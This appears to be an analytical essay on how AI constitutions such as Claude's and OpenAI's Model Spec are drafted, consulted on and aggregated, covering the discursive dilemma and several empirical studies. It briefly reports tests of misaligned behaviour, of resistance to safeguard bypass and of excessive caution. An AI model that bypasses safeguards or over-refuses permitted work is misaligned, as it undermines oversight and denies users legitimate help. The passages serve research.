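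The new format also makes public voting harder, because people can rate a list of principles one at a time but can't easily vote on a long argument in which one paragraph qualifies another. OpenAI's approach of asking people to judge example answers would still work, and so would asking them about a few central choices. For example, the constitution generally puts safety and human oversight ahead of broader ethical considerations when the two conflict. Drafters could ask the public about that choice in one sentence and publish the level of support in each group.

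Anthropic expects to revise Claude's constitution, but the blogger thezvi points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the document doesn't say who must approve a change. He suggests that Anthropic should always consult the constitution's lead author and the latest Claude model, and say so publicly if it overrides them.

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and a group drawn from different parts of the company approves the final version. Regular sources of changes include public feedback, internal testing, safety policy and new products. People outside the company can therefore influence the text, but they can't vote on it or block a change.

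### Larger consultations, further from the text

Anthropic's later consultations have involved more people. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes the company's discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic hopes these discussions "might inform" the constitution and how it tests its models.

In one session, scholars discussed how a mentor can help someone act on their values under pressure. This led Anthropic to experiment with giving Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments during a task. The company reports less misaligned behaviour in several internal tests, but it doesn't yet know whether the reminder or the pause to use the tool caused the improvement. A survey of existing proposals would probably have missed the idea for the tool.

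Most of the other contributions are harder to trace. A participant quoted in Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* said that everyone at his meeting wanted to listen, but that there was also a question of what to do with the information. According to the article, the discussions became better organised over time.

Anthropic also surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 about their hopes and fears for AI. In the survey, 48% ranked curing diseases among their top three hopes, and 64% feared that AI would cause job losses (Anthropic, 2026). In *Inviting hard questions* (2026), Anthropic mentions another survey, of 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, and promises to report publicly on what it does about people's concerns.

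Neither account links these results to particular passages in the constitution. Such links would be hard to draw from these questions, since a fear of job losses doesn't show how a chatbot should answer someone who wants to automate a colleague's work. The 1,000 participants in 2023 influenced a text more directly than the 52,000 in 2025, because they voted on sentences that became principles. A large survey can still help drafters choose which subjects to ask about in more detail.

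### Who should write the rules?

The case for public involvement starts from how many people these documents affect. OpenAI says that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that, when people disagree about values, developers should look for principles widely held to be fair. People may accept a rule they dislike if the process that produced it didn't give anyone an arbitrary advantage.

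Developers have good reasons to keep a large role in drafting. They know what their models can do, they can consider risks across millions of conversations, and someone has to make the parts of the text fit together. But these reasons don't establish that developers should also settle questions of value on which the public is divided. Consultation doesn't automatically make the result legitimate either. Huang and colleagues warn against overstating how well their participants represented the US public, and a company could use a survey to defend a decision it had already made.

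*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who, after three months of training, would choose three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, researchers and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. To be eligible for federal contracts, companies would have to train their models on one of the three.

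This would give the public a real decision, and offering three constitutions could accommodate some disagreement, depending on the council's voting rule. If a simple majority chose each constitution, the same 51 people could choose all three, whereas a proportional rule would let a group of about a third of the council choose one. The council's training would also need careful oversight, because Frazier wants experts from government and industry to prepare the material, and industry has an interest in the outcome.

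Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, would instead tie the constitution's undefined ethical terms to human rights law. Anthropic's earlier constitution similarly took eight of its 58 principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. An outside standard can protect a minority even when most survey participants would vote against it. But rights such as privacy and free expression can conflict, and someone would still have to interpret them for a chatbot.

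A developer could combine these proposals by using human rights to set minimum protections and asking a randomly chosen panel about the contested choices that remain. For each choice, it could publish each group's level of support, what objectors said and why the developer adopted or rejected their suggestions. Dissenters could then see whether their objections were dropped during moderation, outvoted or overruled by the developer.

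## Making the adopted statements work as one document

In most consultations, stakeholders approve statements one at a time, and drafters then combine the approved statements into a text. Each statement may have wide support, but the statements can contradict one another, and few people may accept them all. For example, if ten stakeholders vote, statements A and B could pass with seven votes each even though only five people accept both.

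The gap widens as a document gets longer. If 85% of people accept each of 75 principles, the average person still rejects about eleven of them. That person may be able to live with all eleven, but votes on separate statements don't show whether they can.

### Three consistent voters, one inconsistent text

Suppose three voters are choosing rules for a chatbot and consider these clauses:

- P: refuse requests that could cause serious harm.
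- Q: home-chemistry instructions could cause serious harm.
- R: refuse to give home-chemistry instructions.

All three agree that R belongs in the document if P and Q are both right, and that nothing else would justify it.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | accept | accept | accept |
| Voter 2 | accept | reject | reject |
| Voter 3 | reject | accept | reject |
| Majority | accept | accept | reject |

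Each voter's answers are consistent. Voter 2 thinks home chemistry is safe enough, so P gives no reason to refuse. Voter 3 thinks it is dangerous but doesn't want a chatbot to refuse everything dangerous, perhaps because any library has the same information. Yet majorities adopt P and Q, which together require the chatbot to refuse, and reject R by two to one.

Leaving R out of the text doesn't help, because a chatbot that follows P and Q will still refuse, which two of the three voters oppose. If the drafters instead add the opposite of R as a clause, the document requires the chatbot both to refuse and to answer.

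Legal scholars noticed the same pattern in courts. A majority of judges can find that a valid contract existed, and a different majority that the defendant's behaviour would breach it, while only a minority finds both and holds the defendant liable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, the philosopher Philip Pettit named this the "discursive dilemma" because it can affect any group that needs a common position on several connected questions.

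### The List–Pettit theorem

Majority voting is not the only procedure with this problem. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, looked for a way to turn individual answers into group answers that meets these conditions:

- It works for every combination of individual answers, as long as each person's own answers are complete and fit together (universal domain).
- Swapping two people's answers changes nothing (anonymity).
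- The group's answer on a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and in the same way for every statement (systematicity).
- The group's answers are complete, consistent and deductively closed. It accepts each statement or its opposite, never accepts both, and accepts whatever follows logically from the statements it has accepted.

List and Pettit proved that no procedure meets all these conditions when the questions include two independent statements and their combination ("P and Q").

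The three voters show why. Under anonymity and systematicity, statements accepted by the same number of voters must get the same result. Two voters accept P, two accept Q, and two accept the opposite of R, so the procedure must accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, the group accepts P and Q but denies R, which follows from them. If it rejects them, completeness means that the group accepts R while denying both of the grounds for it. List and Pettit extend the argument to groups of any size above one.

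Systematicity is the easiest condition to dispute, since drafters may have good reasons to treat a general principle differently from a ruling on one topic. But weakening it doesn't help much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later theorem by Dietrich and List that, in place of systematicity, requires the group's answer on each statement to depend only on individual answers to that statement, and requires the group to accept anything that everyone accepts. If the statements are closely enough connected, only a dictatorship satisfies these conditions. Arrow's theorem follows as a special case.

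### Ways out

One solution is to vote only on the premises, P and Q, and derive R from the results. The chatbot then refuses home-chemistry requests, and the document contains general rules that also cover new cases.

However, voting on premises can commit a group to something every member opposes. List and Pettit describe three workers who own a company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these points, so each point passes by two to one, and the group must make a sacrifice that all three reject.

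Voting only on the conclusion, R, gives the result that most voters want on home chemistry. But voters 2 and 3 reject R for opposite reasons, so their votes don't help decide how the chatbot should answer a question about eating wild mushrooms. The 2023 public consultation on a constitution for Claude was closer to voting on premises, because participants judged general principles. OpenAI's survey was closer to voting on conclusions, because participants ranked answers to particular prompts and OpenAI then looked for rules that would explain the rankings.

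Drafters can also take the clauses in a fixed order and let earlier decisions limit later ones. With three voters, the order decides who wins:

| Order of votes | Result | Whose position |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | adopt all three | Voter 1 |
| R, P, Q | adopt only P | Voter 2 |
| R, Q, P | adopt only Q | Voter 3 |

A company that amends its document over several years goes through the clauses in some order, whether or not it chose that order deliberately.

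Another approach is to choose the consistent set of answers that differs least from what the voters said. Adopting all three clauses contradicts four of the nine individual answers. Adopting only P also contradicts four, as does adopting only Q, and adopting nothing contradicts five, so three sets tie. Ties are less likely in larger groups. Suppose that of 100 people, 30 accept all three clauses, 40 accept only P and 30 accept only Q. The nearest consistent set contains P alone. It drops Q, which has the narrowest majority, even though 60 people accept it.

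That is an odd way to decide whether home chemistry is dangerous, and the result also depends on how the drafters divide the text. If they split R into two clauses and the three voters vote on both as they voted on R, adopting everything is no longer one of the tied options. *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation* (Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger, 2009) assesses methods of this kind by how well they select the right conclusion, but that test applies only if one conclusion is factually right.

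In this example, it is probably best to settle Q first, because Q is a factual claim. If the evidence shows that Q is true, voter 2 has a reason to accept R, which then passes by two to one. If Q is false, nobody has a reason to accept R. The majorities are consistent either way, unless voter 2 decides that P was too broad. This method doesn't work when all the clauses express values.

Drafters could also require more support for every clause. If each of k statements has support above (k − 1)/k, the statements are guaranteed to be consistent. Fewer than one person in k rejects each statement, so at least one person accepts them all, and that person's views are consistent. With three statements, each needs more than two thirds support, so neither P nor Q passes. With 75 principles, each needs more than 98.7%, which would leave most documents nearly empty.

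### Why better models of disagreement don't remove the problem

The three voters answered every question carefully, so a perfect model of their disagreement would reproduce the table above, including its contradictory majorities. If each voter stood for a group of the same size, a bridging score would rank P and Q equally and R lower, so a cut-off between the two scores would adopt P and Q without R. Separate answer keys would give each group a consistent position, but taking a majority across the keys would bring the contradiction back.

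Drafters can still use a model to see when a contradiction is likely. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that the paradox disappears if an odd number of voters can stand in a line so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The voter in the middle then belongs to every majority, so the group adopts that person's answers, which are consistent.

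The three voters can't form such a line. Voter 1 is the only one who accepts R, so voter 1 must stand at an end. Voters 2 and 3 would then both need the one place next to voter 1, voter 2 because of P and voter 3 because of Q.

An item-response model with one scale describes a population that roughly fits List's condition. If the model predicts the votes well, contradictions between majorities are less likely. If it predicts them badly, drafters should check the adopted clauses against one another with particular care. Drafters can also use a model of individual raters to estimate how many people would accept the whole set, which they can't do from the vote totals for separate statements.

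### Choosing principles by how they behave together

Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, tried to build shorter constitutions from principles that serve different purposes. They collected 495 candidate items from sources including Anthropic's earlier constitution, the 2023 public consultation and psychological research on values, then reduced them to 185, mainly by choosing among the sources. From the consultation, they dropped the finished public constitution and kept only the 20 participant statements with the most agreement and the 20 with the most disagreement.

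After the items were rewritten as principles for choosing between two answers, a small language model applied each principle to 1,800 conversations. Its choices matched people's preferences 57.8% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for guessing. Positive wording, such as "most reliable" instead of "least unreliable", raised the odds of a match by 27%, which is equivalent to raising the match rate from 55% to about 61%.

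The researchers next reduced the 185 principles to 14, using methods that psychologists developed for shortening questionnaires. They treated two principles as closely related if both led to the same choices across many conversations. They drew a network of these relationships, removed near-duplicates and found six clusters. They then kept the principles that had reasonably strong links to the others and stayed in the same cluster when the researchers repeated the analysis on resampled data.

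To test the method, the researchers applied it separately to the 58 principles in Anthropic's earlier constitution, reducing them to 15. They then trained one model with all 58 principles and another with only the 15.

| Test | Starting model | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Excessive caution (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
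| Handling requests for misuse | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| General knowledge | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| Mathematics | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.484 |

The short list worked about as well as the long one, which suggests that many of the 58 principles added little. Only one model was trained on each list, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

The trained models scored better on safety but did not follow their constitutions better overall. A separate language model compared their answers with the starting model's, one principle at a time. Averaged over all 58 principles, it chose the trained models' answers only about 46% of the time. They won 63% of comparisons on avoiding aggression but only about 25% on putting humanity first. Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models learn specific prohibitions more easily than abstract ideals. Alternatively, the principles may have conflicted,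 since a more cautious answer can be less helpful, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The method helps find repetition in a long draft, but it doesn't measure whether people support a principle. A principle that is rarely relevant but matters greatly to a minority may have links too weak for the method to keep. The method also doesn't determine which principle should take priority when two conflict. Kyrychenko and colleagues acknowledge that such conflicts are inevitable in any constitution.

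### Judging single principles and whole constitutions

People can rate the principles in two constitutions almost equally and still strongly prefer one constitution over the other. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues compared two constitutions of ten principles each in *Beyond Preferences* (2026). They built one from the reasons raters gave for preferring certain chatbot answers and from people's general statements about how AI should behave. For the other, a language model guessed the principles behind raters' choices without seeing their reasons.

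Of 51 people who saw both lists in full, 41 preferred the reasons-and-values list for themselves, and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. Forty-three rated it as having a stronger moral grounding, two favored the other list, and six rated them equally.

Another 50 people each rated six principles, three from each list, without seeing the full lists. They showed no significant preference for either list's principles, whether for themselves or for governing AI. They also rated the principles on seven qualities, and Bell and colleagues report no significant difference on six. On fairness, the principles from the less popular list scored slightly higher (4.33 against 4.08 out of 5).

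Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. A simpler explanation is that participants noticed what the less popular list left out. Most of that list is about clear, detailed and polite answers. Nobody has much reason to reject "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer", but ten rules of that kind don't address bias or false information. All 70 comments that mentioned valuing safety, ethics or fairness came from participants who preferred the other list. The two groups also had different tasks, and choosing between two lists may reveal preferences that don't show up in ratings when nearly everything scores about 4 out of 5.

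Even the preferred list has gaps. One principle favours imitating whatever style and character the user specifies, and another requires a friendly, kind and respectful manner. The list has no rule for which one applies when a user asks for a rude character.

### The same principles, different decisions

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much such gaps matter. They used lists of principles that a language model had written to try to explain people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. They kept each list fixed and changed only how they combined its principles into a decision.

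Suppose three principles favour giving a detailed answer to a question about home chemistry, and a fourth, about avoiding harm, favours refusing. Going by the number of principles on each side leads to the detailed answer, while a rule that puts avoiding harm first leads to a refusal. A language model that reads the whole list could do either, and may do so for reasons that aren't in the list.

The researchers compared these three methods across three datasets and six sets of models. Their priority rule followed whichever relevant principle had best predicted people's choices in the training data. They also tested a refined version of each list, after removing weak principles and rewriting unclear ones.

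| Methods compared | Agreement, original principles | Agreement, refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model and majority of principles | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Language model and priority rule | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Majority of principles and priority rule | 83.4% | 85.7% |

Two unrelated methods that each chose between two answers, picking each half the time, would agree 50% of the time. At an agreement rate of 73.4%, much of the decision therefore still depends on which method is used. Clifford and colleagues conclude that a list of principles is "not yet an executable decision rule".

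Models also differed in how they interpreted the same principle. When two models both judged a principle relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 72% or 73% of the time (the paper gives both figures). One model agreed with itself 80.5% of the time when it repeated the task, so random variation explains only part of the disagreement.

Better wording helped, but the language model's decisions still differed from the majority of principles more than a fifth of the time. These lists were short and had no explanations or stated priorities. A longer document that ranks its aims, as Claude's 2026 constitution does for safety and broader ethics, may leave less for the reader to interpret, but Clifford and colleagues did not test one.

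The result also affects how drafters should merge similar statements. If a developer counts each principle separately, three versions of "be helpful" have three times the weight of one. Merging them can change the chatbot's behaviour even if everybody agrees they mean the same thing.

### Ratifying the full text

Drafters should therefore ask stakeholders to approve the final document as well as its parts. Bell and colleagues recommend the same for constitutions produced by their method, which they describe as candidates for discussion and ratification. Stakeholders should vote after all merging and rewording is finished, and they should compare the text with the current rules or a rival draft, since the comparison may reveal gaps that are hard to notice in one list alone.

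A single vote on the whole text gives power to whoever assembles it, because they can attach an unpopular clause to popular ones. Publishing the vote on each clause makes this easier to spot. Drafters can also ask each person to name any clause they could not accept, and report the answers by group.

Before the vote, drafters can have several people and several AI models apply the text to the same set of realistic requests. Clifford and colleagues suggest sending cases with unstable results back to people for revision. Sometimes a clause is too broad. "Home chemistry" covers both growing salt crystals and making toxic gas, and all three voters might accept a version of R that covers only the gas. In other cases, the text needs a priority, such as preventing serious harm over giving a complete answer. Any new wording or priority needs its own vote, since nobody has approved it yet.

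Some conflicts will remain. A governing document can record that voters adopted P and Q but rejected R by two to one, and give each side's reasons, whereas CoVal's core version left out conflicting criteria. The document also needs a temporary rule for home-chemistry requests, because each model may otherwise resolve the conflict differently, and a date for reviewing that rule.
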